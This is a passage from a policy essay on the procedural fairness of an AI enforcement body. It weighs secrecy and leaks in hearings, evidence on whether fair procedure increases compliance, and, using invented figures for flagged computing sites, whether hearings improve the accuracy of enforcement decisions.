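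In a confidentiality ring, named outside lawyers and experts can see the evidence but the target cannot. The European Union's enforcement procedure for AI provides for one. The lawyers usually work for the target and can keep talking to it, so long as they don't reveal what they have read. This is fairer than a special advocate, because the target chooses people it trusts and they can bring in experts. But members of the ring can't show a document to the engineer who would know whether it is right. In a field as small as frontier AI, the body may also struggle to find experts who have no ties to a rival.

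### How much must the target know?

The European Court of Human Rights set a minimum for disclosure in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). After the attacks of September 2001, Britain detained foreign nationals without trial on suspicion of links to terrorism. They could appeal to a tribunal that read both open and secret evidence, with special advocates arguing for them in the closed sessions. The Court accepted that Britain had good reasons for secrecy, but held that each man had to know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate useful instructions.

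Whether the hearing was fair depended on how specific the open allegations were. If the government said that a man had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he could offer an alibi without learning who had seen him there. If it made only general assertions, and the tribunal relied "solely or to a decisive degree" on secret material, the hearing was unfair.

The Court could decide nine men's claims on this point. Five lost because the government had told them about particular equipment, documents and meetings. Of the four who won, two knew only that they were accused of belonging to extremist groups. The other two had seen evidence about the money they had raised or handled, but not the evidence that allegedly linked it to terrorism.

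Applied to AI, the test would let a body keep a good deal secret. If the body accuses a developer of running more than 10^24 operations at a particular site in May, the developer can answer with its computing logs, even if the body doesn't reveal whether it learned of the run from a power meter or an employee. The body could also give the date, version and score of a biological test but withhold the questions. The developer could still check whether the testers had used the right model, and it could run comparable tests of its own. If the body said only that the model was a biological danger, the developer could do almost nothing to respond.

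The approach works less well when the developer disputes the monitoring method. If the system wrongly flagged a harmless run as illegal, the developer may need to know how the system works to prove the error. An independent expert inside a confidentiality ring could examine it instead. The Court also demanded something close to criminal-trial standards because the case concerned men whose detention was long and seemed indefinite. A company with idle chips would probably have a weaker claim to such standards.

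Requiring minimum disclosure can also lead an authority to give up an order. The Law Gazette's *Closed material* reports that in June 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the Strasbourg test and ruled in favour of three men under control orders, which restrict terrorism suspects without a trial. Lord Hoffmann considered himself bound by the European Court's ruling, but he thought it was wrong and warned that it might destroy the control-order system. The government later revoked the orders against two of the men because it was unwilling to disclose more. An AI enforcement body could face the same choice between keeping a monitoring method secret and keeping an order in force.

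Officials can also claim more secrecy than they need. In the Anthropic case, the government invoked a statute that lets it limit disclosure, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had filed its entire administrative record publicly.

### Do hearings leak?

Secrets sometimes leak from protected proceedings. In 1991 the US Navy cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft, the A-12, and demanded about $1.35 billion back from the builders. They sued, arguing that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. In an arrangement close to a confidentiality ring, the government gave ten members of their litigation team access to secrets about two earlier stealth aircraft, and four of the ten could see the most sensitive parts. Secrets still leaked, according to the Supreme Court's 2011 opinion in the case, which FindLaw reproduces.

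In March 1993 a former Navy official, questioned by both sides, revealed military secrets that neither side's lawyers had clearance to know. Copies of the testimony circulated widely, and lawyers quoted it in unsealed court filings for about a month before security officials noticed. More secrets leaked in another witness session that July. The court's opinion does not blame the ten people with special access. The leaks came from live testimony that nobody had checked before it circulated. An enforcement body could reduce that risk by taking written answers and having security staff read them before they are shared.

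Refusing to answer can also leak information. The Court noted that the government kept claiming secrecy even after it had opened the files on the two known aircraft, which suggested that other secret stealth programmes existed. The Court decided that nobody could try the dispute safely and left both sides where they were, so the Navy did not get its $1.35 billion.

Agencies also lose secrets without holding any hearing. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA disclosed that intruders had broken into a system holding chemical plants' security assessments, though it found no evidence that they had taken data. Courts can be hacked too. In January 2021 the federal judiciary disclosed an apparent breach of its electronic filing system and told courts to keep their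 most sensitive documents on paper or on isolated computers.

These cases are too few and too different to show whether secrets leak more often from hearings than from agencies. A fair comparison would need the number of secret files in each setting and an estimate of undetected leaks. It would also have to separate leaks caused by a hearing from those that would have happened anyway, since the agency holds the file either way.

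The added risk of a leak is easier to reason about than the total risk. Suppose that 200 of the body's staff can open a case file and a confidentiality ring admits ten outsiders. If everyone is equally likely to leak, the ring raises the risk by about 5%. If each outsider is five times as likely to leak as a staff member, perhaps because the target pays their fees, the risk rises by about 25%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out hackers, who might find a law firm's computers easier to enter than the body's. The body could avoid most of that extra exposure to hacking by making the outsiders read the file on its premises and leave without copies.

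## Does fair procedure make firms and states comply more willingly?

Due process causes delay and leaks, but its supporters expect targets that feel fairly treated to comply more willingly, and this is the benefit they cite most often. Psychologists use the term "procedural justice" for how fair people think an authority's process was, apart from the decision it reached. Even a small gain in willingness could matter a lot to a body that relies on developers to report their own training runs. But most of the research concerns individuals' dealings with the police, such as roadside checks on motorists, which have little in common with regulating a company that owns a data centre.

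### Why fairness might produce obedience

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker distinguished control over a decision, which a judge usually keeps, from control over the process, the power to choose what evidence and arguments the judge hears. People in their simulated disputes preferred procedures that let them present their own case and tended to rate those procedures as fairer even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that someone who can't decide the case can at least influence what the judge knows.

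People seem to value a hearing for more than the chance to change the decision. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) describes an experiment in which students received a target for a work task. Some could comment before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never commented did.

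Allan Lind and Tom Tyler's *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) proposes that people judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them. When an official listens politely, people feel they are being treated as full members, and so follow the group's rules more readily. A company's managers care about its standing, but it isn't obvious that the company itself does.

Tyler built a theory of obedience on these ideas in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In this theory, fair treatment leads people to see an authority as legitimate, meaning entitled to make decisions and be obeyed, and they then obey even when they could get away with disobeying. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, 2018) lists six things that Tyler thinks people look for: a chance to tell their side, consistency,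 impartiality, accurate information, someone who can correct mistakes, and respect. Showing respect takes an official a few minutes, while an appeal can take more than a year. An enforcement body therefore can't infer from a finding that "fairness" works how much time it has to spend on fair procedure.

### Surveys and the problem of cause

Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. *Procedural Justice in Policing*, which reviews this line of research, reports that belief in the legitimacy of the police predicted compliance even after Tyler allowed for age, gender, race, income and education.

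Many researchers have since run similar surveys. Walters and Bolger (2019) combined 64 studies in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*. People who thought procedures were fair tended to see authorities as legitimate, and people who saw authorities as legitimate tended to comply. The direct link from fairness to compliance was fairly weak, and it was not statistically significant when only studies that followed people over time were included. These results are still consistent with Tyler's theory, in which fairness increases compliance by making authorities seem legitimate.

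The harder problem is that none of this shows that treating people better would change what they do. Someone who respects the law may give an officer the benefit of the doubt, and someone who often breaks it will meet officers in worse circumstances. Either would produce the same correlation between perceived fairness and compliance. In AI too, a developer that already means to comply could easily get on well with inspectors and call them fair because it has little to hide.

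Nagin and Telep argued in 2017 that researchers had mistaken a correlation for a cause. Nagin and Telep (2020) reviewed the newer evidence in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* and reached much the same conclusion. They doubted that fairer policing reduces crimes against people and property, though they thought it worth having for its own sake and saw some indirect support for respectful policing in research on body-worn cameras.

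In *The limits of procedural justice*, David Thacher agrees about the evidence but adds that a tactic needs moral scrutiny even if it gets people to comply. An enforcement body sometimes makes mistakes, and if a courteous inspector persuades a developer to accept a wrongful stop, the body has gained compliance without correcting its mistake.

### When police changed how they treated people

Experiments can test whether fair treatment causes compliance because they assign the treatment at random. Police in Queensland, Australia, ran a well-known one at roadside breath tests, described by Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (2013). The researchers randomly assigned 60 operations, half to the usual brisk test and half to a script in which officers explained that they were stopping drivers at random, asked for their views on local policing and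 thanked them. The script added about a minute to each stop. In a questionnaire, drivers who heard it rated the police as fairer and reported more willingness to comply. But only around 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire, and it recorded their opinions and intentions, not whether they later drove drunk.

Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland, described in *Enhancing Public Trust and Police Legitimacy During Road Traffic Encounters* (2015). Drivers stopped under the new approach rated their treatment as less fair, and were less satisfied, than drivers in the comparison group. Their general trust in the police did not measurably change. When MacQueen and Bradford looked into the failure, they found poor communication within the force and officers who felt that their own managers were treating them unfairly. An enforcement body could have the same problems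 if it gave its inspectors a script and told them to be fair.

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger American trial that measured crime as well as opinions. The researchers randomly split 120 crime hot spots in three cities, and the 28 officers who patrolled them, into two groups. Officers in one group received intensive training in procedural justice, while those in the other worked under a standard condition. The trial lasted an average of nine months in each city. Trained officers behaved more fairly in the field and made far fewer arrests. Residents of their hot spots were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, and recorded crime fell by 14% relative to the other hot spots.

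Yet Weisburd and colleagues found no significant difference in how fair or legitimate residents thought the police were. Crime fell, but apparently not for the reason Tyler's theory gives. Residents' opinions may take longer than nine months to change, or the trained officers may have reduced crime in some other way. With only 28 officers, a few unusually good ones could also account for much of the difference in crime. Walters and Bolger discuss an earlier review of police initiatives with a similar pattern, in which compliance and cooperation improved but belief in the police's legitimacy did not.

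The trials provide some evidence that treating people better makes them more willing to comply, but no evidence that a right to appeal does, because nobody in the trials gained a new right.

### Nursing homes, tax letters and chemical factories

The study closest to safety regulation took place in Australian nursing homes. In 1987 the national government took over inspecting the homes and introduced 31 standards of care. A team of at least two inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, rated it on every standard, and then went through the ratings with the staff. If they disputed a rating, the team sometimes came back for more information. In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) asked the directors of 341 homes how fair the inspectors had been and checked whether compliance had improved at a second inspection, mostly 18 to 20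 months after the first.

Directors who rated the process as fairer tended to be more satisfied with the inspection programme (a correlation of 0.54), while the marks their homes received had almost no relation to their satisfaction. But their homes did not clearly improve more. Each extra point on a ten-point fairness scale predicted a gain of 0.15 standards out of 31, with a standard error of 0.20. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would therefore predict 1.5 more standards met, with a margin of error from about 2.4 fewer to 5.4 more, so the overall effect could be zero or big enough to matter.

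One component, which Makkai and Braithwaite called control, did predict improvement. They measured it by asking directors whether inspectors had given them enough chance to put their point of view, had taken notice of it, and had let it influence the final ratings. The other five components (consistency, impartiality, accuracy, respect for rights and ease of correcting mistakes) did not predict improvement. With six components tested, one could appear to predict improvement by chance, but Makkai and Braithwaite had expected it to be control after watching 58 inspections.

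A bigger worry is that directors answered these questions after the second inspection, so those whose homes had just improved may have remembered their inspectors as better listeners. Inspectors who listened might also have given more generous marks, though that seems less likely, because independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed very closely.

Expected punishment explained improvement no better than fairness did. In the same analysis, homes did not improve more when their directors expected sanctions to be more likely and harsher. Braithwaite and Makkai had earlier interviewed 410 directors for *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*. They found partial support for the view that the chance of detection predicts compliance, but none for the certainty or severity of punishment. Praise was the strongest influence that Makkai and Braithwaite measured. Homes met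 0.62 more standards for each extra point on a scale of how much inspectors used praise. Braithwaite (1994), in *Trust and Compliance*, also found that compliance improved more where inspectors trusted the managers.

All this happened in an industry with little to dispute, where directors agreed on average with 28.5 of the 31 ratings they received. A developer ordered to abandon a training run will probably agree with its regulator much less, and praise won't do much to make up for the loss.

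Michael Wenzel's *A Letter from the Tax Office* (2006) reports a field experiment with 2,052 Australian taxpayers who had failed to file a declaration. The experiment compared the standard reminder with one that explained the tax office's decisions and another that was more considerate. A group of 199 students had rated both new letters as fairer than the standard one. It is much less clear whether the new letters persuaded more people to file. *Principles of procedural fairness in reminder letters*, which appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment, describes the evidence as "weak and inconsistent", with some promising results. A letter is also a very limited form of fair procedure, since it gives the taxpayer no chance to talk.

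Some AI developers may object to any limits on training, so it matters whether fair procedure improves compliance among people who reject the law itself. Murphy, Tyler and Curtis (2009), in *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, used surveys on tax, social security and law enforcement, and found that procedural justice mattered more to the compliance of people who questioned the law than of people who accepted it. If the same is true of AI developers, fair treatment would matter most for those most opposed to the limits.

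Murphy's later paper, *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice* (2016), complicates this. It found that fairness had much the same relation to self-reported compliance whether or not people were resistant. Fairness also reduced resistance over time, but not among people who had dismissed the authority altogether. A developer that complains loudly about its inspectors might therefore resist less if they listen, but one that has already decided to move its chips abroad probably won't.

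In the strongest experiment on firms, Malesky and Taussig (2019, *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*) worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which has close ties to the government. The experiment covered 1,200 firms that faced a new rule on hazardous chemicals. The Chamber told one group about the draft rule and asked for comments. It gave a second group the same information without asking for comments, and showed a control group a general video about its consultation work. About a year later, it offered every firm a visit from a chemical safety auditor.

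Of the 830 firms that took part in the second round, 38% refused to let the auditor onto the factory floor. Firms that had the chance to comment were about nine percentage points more likely than the control group to let the auditor in, while firms that got only information were no more likely to. The share of commenting firms that thought officials understood their business also rose by 24 percentage points, compared with 17 among the others. Of the firms invited to comment, 72% had nothing substantive to say, and the effect on compliance did not depend on those that did. Being invited to comment seems to have mattered more than any change a firm won.

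The effect on safety is less certain. Firms given the chance to comment met 42% of the relevant requirements, compared with 36% in the control group. (A summary by the research network J-PAL, *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, gives 40.9% and 35.4%.) But these figures count firms that refused access as meeting none of the requirements, so part of the gap comes from the difference in access. Malesky and Taussig calculated that the result holds if refusing firms were no more than half as likely to comply as the others. Their preregistered plan did not list access as a measure of compliance.

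Access would still be very valuable to an enforcement body that can't see inside a data centre without the owner's help. The result is hard to apply here mainly because these firms were commenting on a future rule, and nobody was accusing them of anything. A developer facing an order to stop is much less friendly to the enforcer and has something to lose by giving it access.

### Would AI developers respond the same way?

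The directors in Australia ran small organisations and met their inspectors in person. At a large AI company, lawyers would answer the enforcement body, executives would weigh the cost of obeying, and a board might have to approve the response. Each of them could think the body is fair and still advise the company to contest its decisions.

Research on corporate officers gives limited reason to expect that fair procedure makes firms comply more willingly. Rorie and colleagues surveyed 717 American professionals with environmental responsibilities at companies of all sizes, about 12% of those they could reach. Each read up to three short stories in which a manager broke environmental rules or went beyond them, and estimated the chance that they would do the same. Views about fair procedure had very little effect. People who thought regulators should leave the blameless alone were less willing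 to ignore an order to comply, but no less willing to release toxins or mislabel waste. A belief that regulators should hear a person's defence made no clear difference to willingness to commit any of these three violations. A request from the boss, however, made people more willing to break the rules.

This is an indirect test, because it asked managers what they value, not how any regulator had treated them. A study of real disputes by Lind, Kulik and colleagues, which Makkai and Braithwaite describe, is more encouraging. It found that corporate litigants in American civil suits that courts had first sent to arbitration were more likely to accept the award, and less likely to insist on a trial, if they judged the arbitration fair. If the same were true of AI, a quick hearing that developers respected could save the body some long appeals. But this is a correlation, and a company that gets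 a good award may be more likely to call the process fair.

The main reason to doubt that fair procedure makes firms comply more willingly is the amount of money at stake. A developer that could earn $1.2 billion by delaying an order for a year has a strong motive to do so, whatever it thinks of the inspectors, and no experiment has tested whether fair treatment can outweigh an incentive that large. Firms also obey orders they consider unjust when the law leaves them little choice, as Anthropic did in 2026, but that compliance isn't voluntary.

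However, most of what an enforcement body needs from developers is less demanding than giving up a model. For example, it needs engineers to mention odd test results that no rule requires them to report, and security teams to call before they are sure something is wrong. Fairness could well affect whether they do, because the company would gain little by staying silent and the enforcement body would never find out.

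Firms that resent a regulator can also do harm that inspectors don't see. The director of a nursing home trade association told Makkai and Braithwaite that homes that thought a fine was unfair would recover the money by cutting the food budget, and blame the bureaucrats for it. An AI developer that resented its regulator could cut back on safety tests that nobody had required.

There is some evidence that employees respond to fairness even if their companies don't. *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (Tyler and Blader, 2005) found that staff followed workplace rules more willingly when they saw management as legitimate and thought its values matched their own. But those employees were responding to their employer's fairness, so a fair enforcement body can't make up for a chief executive who tells engineers to keep quiet.

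The small number of frontier developers changes the arithmetic as well. Suppose there are ten, and each has an independent 90% chance of complying. The chance that all ten comply is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

If fair treatment raised each developer's chance of complying to 95%, the chance that all ten comply would rise to about 60%. That is a large gain from a small change in each firm, but it leaves a 40% chance that at least one breaks the rules. A nursing home regulator can accept some violations if average compliance improves, but a regulator trying to prevent catastrophe would still need monitoring and the power to stop a run by force. These numbers are invented and treat each developer's choice as independent. Real developers would watch one another, so a single firm that got away with a breach could make the others less willing to comply.

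### Do states care about fair procedure?

International lawyers have argued that fair procedure makes states more willing to comply. Thomas Franck's *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) argues that states are more inclined to follow a rule when they believe it was made and is applied through a proper process. In his account, clear rules that apply to everyone encourage compliance more than vague ones with exceptions for the powerful. By that standard, if a treaty let two countries block findings against themselves, other countries would be less inclined to comply with it.

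In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes observed that states obey most treaties most of the time, although other states rarely punish breaches. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to change an economy. A government with one of these problems needs help more than punishment. Their remedy, which they called managing compliance, is to ask the government to explain itself, agree with it on what the rule means, and work out a plan for complying.

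The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, shows how this can work. In 1995 Russia told the other members that it would miss the deadline to stop producing several of these chemicals. A committee questioned Russian officials about their plans. The members then restricted where Russia could export the chemicals and arranged international funding on condition that it kept reporting its progress. Russia objected to the restrictions but ended production in 2000. The hearing brought out the problem and helped to produce a plan, but it's impossible to say how much it contributed on its own, because Russia also received substantial funding and faced limits on its trade.

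George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the main objection in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). States comply with most treaties, they argued, because most treaties ask them to do little that they wouldn't have done anyway. A simplified version of their argument, with a term added for fairness, is that a state complies when

g(d) ≤ s + f

where d is the depth of the rule, meaning how far it moves the state from what it would otherwise do; g(d) is what the state gains by breaking it; s is the punishment it expects; and f is the value it places on obeying a process that it considers fair. A shallow rule has a g(d) close to zero, so states obey it even if s and f are zero too. Their good record under such rules is no evidence that fair procedure works. As rules get deeper, the gain from cheating grows, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded that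 the punishment has to grow with it.

Research on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how hard this question is to settle. Beth Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that governments that had accepted an IMF duty not to restrict certain currency payments mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that governments tended to accept the duty when they were already able to honour it. After she accounted for this, the apparent effect of the commitment was much smaller.

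A halt to frontier AI development would be about as deep as a rule can get, because it would require the United States and China to give up something that many of their leaders think could decide which of them is the stronger power. The f in the formula would have to be enormous to outweigh that, and nobody has shown that it is more than small. Downs and his co-authors are probably right about deliberate cheating by a major power.

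Many breaches would be much less dramatic. A government might lack the staff to inspect its data centres, or count a training run's operations differently from the inspectors. The Chayeses' approach looks better than sanctions for these breaches, as the Kyrgyz aviation case suggests. The enforcement body wouldn't always know which kind of breach it was facing. Asking for an explanation is an easy way to start finding out, provided the dangerous activity stops in the meantime.

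Fair treatment may also count for less if a country thinks that its rivals control the body. Research on individuals offers a loose parallel. *Recent publications on procedural fairness* (2017) summarises a survey of 52,444 people in 27 European countries, which found that fair treatment by the police did much more for trust and willingness to comply in countries with little corruption. People who think the system is rigged may give less weight to how fairly an official treats them, and governments are at least as suspicious.

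### Which kinds of fairness earn cooperation?

The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023) separates fair treatment, which covers respect and trust, from fair decision-making, which covers neutrality and the chance to be heard. Showing respect takes an enforcement body little effort, but studies of regulation offer surprisingly little evidence that it improves compliance. Makkai and Braithwaite had directors rate their inspectors on a scale from courteous to rude, and the rating did not predict improvement. The Queensland and American police trials combined courtesy with listening and neutrality, so their results can't show what courtesy achieves alone.

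Explanation alone has done little better. The tax letter that gave reasons had no reliable effect, and the Vietnamese firms that received only information were no more willing to let inspectors in. A developer still needs to know what an order forbids before it can obey, so the body would have to explain its orders even if doing so earned it no goodwill.

The evidence is strongest for giving people a say that might affect the decision. This was the only component of fairness that predicted improvement in the nursing homes, and an invitation to comment improved compliance in Vietnam. MSHA's early conferences with mine operators also support this. None of these required a trial. In the nursing homes, the discussion followed the inspection, and the final report was ready within ten days of the inspection. An enforcement body could hold a call with a developer's engineers in an afternoon, before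 an interim order if there is time and straight after it otherwise. The results for students who spoke too late to change their targets suggest that a later hearing would keep some, but not all, of the benefit.

The enforcement body would have to take developers' comments seriously. *The danger of not listening to firms* (Malesky and Taussig, 2017) stresses the government's responsiveness as well as the firms' participation. Three months after the Vietnamese firms were interviewed, those in the commenting group received a report on how the draft had changed, with replies to some of the comments. An enforcement body could similarly record each point a developer raised and say whether it had changed the order. The body would still make the decision, and any goodwill it gained by giving way on whether a model was dangerous would not be worth the risk. Makkai and Braithwaite could not separate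 the effect of having a say in the process from that of influencing the result, so a hearing might win less cooperation when the body rarely changes its mind.

Appeals are slow, and there is almost no evidence that they increase compliance, partly because so few people in these studies used them. The nursing homes had six weeks to object to a report and could go to a review panel, but directors hardly ever used the panel and none had gone to court. Many directors had no opinion on how easily they could get a mistake corrected. A right to appeal might still reassure managers who never use it, and it might matter far more in an industry where the parties dispute half the findings.

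A New Jersey inspector told Makkai and Braithwaite that nursing homes rarely appealed state bans on new admissions partly because a ban ended as soon as the home fixed the fault. "Because they control their destiny, they don't challenge it," the inspector said. An interim order on a training run could work the same way if it named the safeguard that the developer must add, or the test that the model must pass, before training resumes. The developer would then have a faster way to resume training than an appeal, unless nobody knew how to fix the problem or the developer believed that the test itself was wrong.

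## Do hearings make enforcement decisions more accurate?

Even if a hearing earned no goodwill, it could be worth the delay if it stopped the enforcement body from making a mistake. A developer knows things about its own computers that outsiders cannot see. If a power meter at a data centre shows the steady load typical of a training run, the operator can open its job logs, name the customer and show that the chips were simulating the weather. An inspector working alone might need weeks to find this out. A wrongly accused operator also has a strong reason to produce the logs. Hearing from the target can also correct technical mistakes, as happened in a California court in the Anthropic case.

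Guilty operators want to clear their names as much as innocent ones do, so a hearing improves accuracy only if innocent operators can produce evidence that guilty ones can't easily fake. Logs that an operator's chips sign automatically would be much better evidence than a letter from its chief executive.

### A thousand computing sites

In an example with invented numbers, an enforcement body monitors 1,000 computing sites, 10 of which are breaking a limit on AI training. Its monitoring flags 90% of the sites in breach and 3% of the rest. The body then holds hearings for the flagged operators, which clear 80% of the innocent ones and 10% of the guilty ones.

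| | Sites in breach | Innocent sites | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Flagged | 9 | about 30 | 23% |
| Flagged and not cleared at a hearing | about 8 | about 6 | 58% |

More than three-quarters of the sites that the monitoring flags are innocent, even though it looks accurate, because innocent sites far outnumber violators. The hearings prevent about 24 wrongful stops, but they also release an average of 0.9 violators, or one in ten of the violators that the body hears.

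Leaving aside the cost of the hearings, that trade is worth making if a missed violation does less than about 26 times as much harm as a wrongful stop (24 divided by 0.9, using unrounded figures). If a wrongful stop costs $50 million, the hearings are worthwhile as long as each released violator causes less than about $1.3 billion in harm on average. A violator with more than about a one in 760 chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster would exceed that limit.

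Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, an economic analysis of legal procedure, gives a general rule for deciding whether to prohibit something that may be harmful. An agency should prohibit it when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

where p is the probability that the activity is harmful, H is the net harm it would do if so, and B is the benefit that the agency would destroy if the activity were harmless. No single standard of proof suits every case. Prohibiting whatever is more likely than not to be harmful would minimise the number of mistakes, but Kaplow points out that a few of them might be enormous.

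A hearing's extra accuracy is useful only if it changes the decision. Under the same rule, that depends on the ratio of H to B. Without hearings, the body should stop every flagged site if H is more than about 3.3 times B. With hearings, it can treat the two groups separately. Sites that fail to clear themselves are 58% likely to be in breach, so the body should stop them if H is more than about three-quarters of B. Sites that do clear themselves still have a 3.6% chance of being in breach, so the body should stop them too if H is more than 26 times B.

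If the ratio is between about 0.7 and 3.3, hearings help enforcement, because they let the body stop sites it would otherwise have to leave alone. If it is between 3.3 and 26, hearings prevent wrongful stops. Above 26, they change nothing, because the body should keep a site shut even when its operator wins the hearing.

People who fear a catastrophe believe that the ratio could be in the thousands. At that ratio, a hearing would be useful only if it released far fewer violators. If it released 1% of them and still cleared 80% of the innocent, the upper limit would rise to 264, and if it released 0.1%, to 2,640. Few kinds of evidence are hard enough to fake for a hearing to reach those rates. The body could also post an inspector for a few months at each site it clears, to reduce the harm a wrongly cleared violator could do.

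Money spent on hearings could also be spent in other ways. Kaplow observes that a country could spend its entire national income on getting one accident claim right, and would ruin itself. In the example, better sensors that flagged only 1% of innocent sites would spare about 20 innocent sites without releasing any violators. A body that can buy such sensors cheaply should probably do so before it pays for long hearings.

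When penalties such as fines are imposed after the event, mistakenly punishing innocent firms can weaken deterrence as well as discourage useful work. A developer that expects a fine whether or not it complies has less to gain from complying.

### Who appeals?

Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that appeals are a cheap way to find mistakes because the losing party often knows whether the decision was wrong. If wrongly treated parties appeal more often than others, a second tribunal can concentrate on a small group of cases that contains most of the errors. Making first hearings more thorough would add costs to every case, including those the first tribunal already gets right.

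The prospect of an appeal may also improve first decisions. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell 2006) argues that adjudicators who can foresee an appeal will take more care in order to avoid one, so society gets much of the benefit of an appeal without paying for it. But officials who expect someone else to catch their mistakes might make less effort.

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, found a weakness in Shavell's argument. If only wronged parties appealed, a judge who knew this could reverse every decision without reading the file. Guilty parties would notice and start appealing too, so an appeal would no longer indicate a mistake. Shavell answered that rules should require judges to ignore the fact that a party appealed and look only at the case, an assumption he defended in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals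 Process* (1996). Schwartz thought a rational judge would have no reason to obey such a rule.

Real judges don't seem to presume that appellants are right. About three-quarters of American appeals fail, according to *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell 2010). That weakens Schwartz's objection, but it also suggests that many parties appeal correct decisions. One reason is that appellants don't pay the court's costs or their opponents'. An AI developer would have a much stronger reason if appealing suspended the decision until the appeal was resolved, and appeals brought for the delay reveal little about which decisions were mistakes.

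A short preliminary review could avoid some of the waste. In Shavell's example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and correcting a mistake is worth $250,000. The review separates cases with a 90% chance of success from those with a 10% chance. For a party that starts with a 25% chance, a full appeal has an expected benefit of $62,500, less than it costs. If a review comes first, fewer than one in five of these cases go on to a full appeal, and the expected cost falls to $38,750, slightly less than the expected benefit of about $42,200. An AI enforcement body could have one outside expert spend a day reading a developer's complaint before it convened a full panel.

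### When judges overrule officials

The American disability programme, which stopped George Eldridge's payments, has a very large appeals system, and its judges often overrule officials. NBER's *Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process* (2011), a summary of research by Hugo Benitez-Silva, Moshe Buchinsky and John Rust, reports that judges awarded benefits in 59% of the cases that reached them. DisabilitySecrets, a legal information site, gives a more recent figure of about 58% in *What Are My Chances of Winning a Social Security Disability Appeal?*

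A reversal doesn't prove that the first official made a mistake. According to DisabilitySecrets, hearings take so long to arrive that many disability applicants are sicker by then. Some judges may also be more generous than others. In 2025 applicants won more than 65% of hearings in Hawaii and Oregon but less than half in Kansas and Arkansas. Similarly, some people who win removal from the United Nations sanctions list may have changed their conduct after they were listed. A developer could also repair a dangerous model between an order and its appeal, and win even though the order was right when it was issued.

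Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust measured errors directly, using a national survey of people who had applied for disability benefits between 1992 and 1996. They compared each official decision with the applicant's own statement about whether poor health prevented all work. By that measure, 58% of rejected applicants were disabled, and 22% of those who received benefits were not. The judges reduced the chance of rejecting a disabled person by ten percentage points, without making awards to other people more likely. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court had assumed that an oral hearing would correct fairly few errors. These figures suggest that hearings correct more, though they concern new applicants and not people who, like Eldridge, were already receiving payments.

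The estimates depend on applicants telling the truth about their health. The researchers defended them by pointing out that 18% of benefit recipients admitted they could work, and that the results were similar after allowing for errors in both measures. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, is much more critical of the judges. It estimated that probably unwarranted awards they made from 2005 to 2014 would cost more than $72 billion over the recipients' lifetimes. The two estimates cover different years and could both be right, but they leave it uncertain whether the judges still improve accuracy.

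Applicants who were refused by mistake were also more likely to appeal. In the survey, 73% of disabled applicants appealed after a first refusal, compared with 47% of the others. If the operators of the 14 sites in the example appealed at these rates, about 53% of the appeals would come from innocent operators, who run 42% of the sites. This would help the second tribunal somewhat, but far less than in the ideal case of Shavell's argument.

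The disability system is slow. NBER cites an official estimate of 1,153 days to go through every stage of appeal. Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust designed a statistical test to replace the first decision, and estimated that it would cut wrongful awards at that stage from 29% to 18% and wrongful refusals from 67% to 53%. Better first decisions might therefore prevent more errors than appeals correct, and do so sooner.

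### Do opposing sides find more facts?

Lawyers often claim that two opposing advocates will find more of the truth than one neutral investigator. Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested this in the laboratory in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972). They first led some participants to expect guilt. That expectation influenced verdicts less when two opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one neutral person did. An official who has just seen a monitoring alarm is in much the same position as the participants who were led to expect guilt.

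A second experiment, reported in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), examined how people search for facts. In it, 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a case about a stabbing and a claim of self-defence. The students bought facts with points they wanted to keep, and each new fact took more points than the last. Some worked for a client and earned more if the client won. Others were told to help the judge reach a fair decision, and their pay did not depend on the result.

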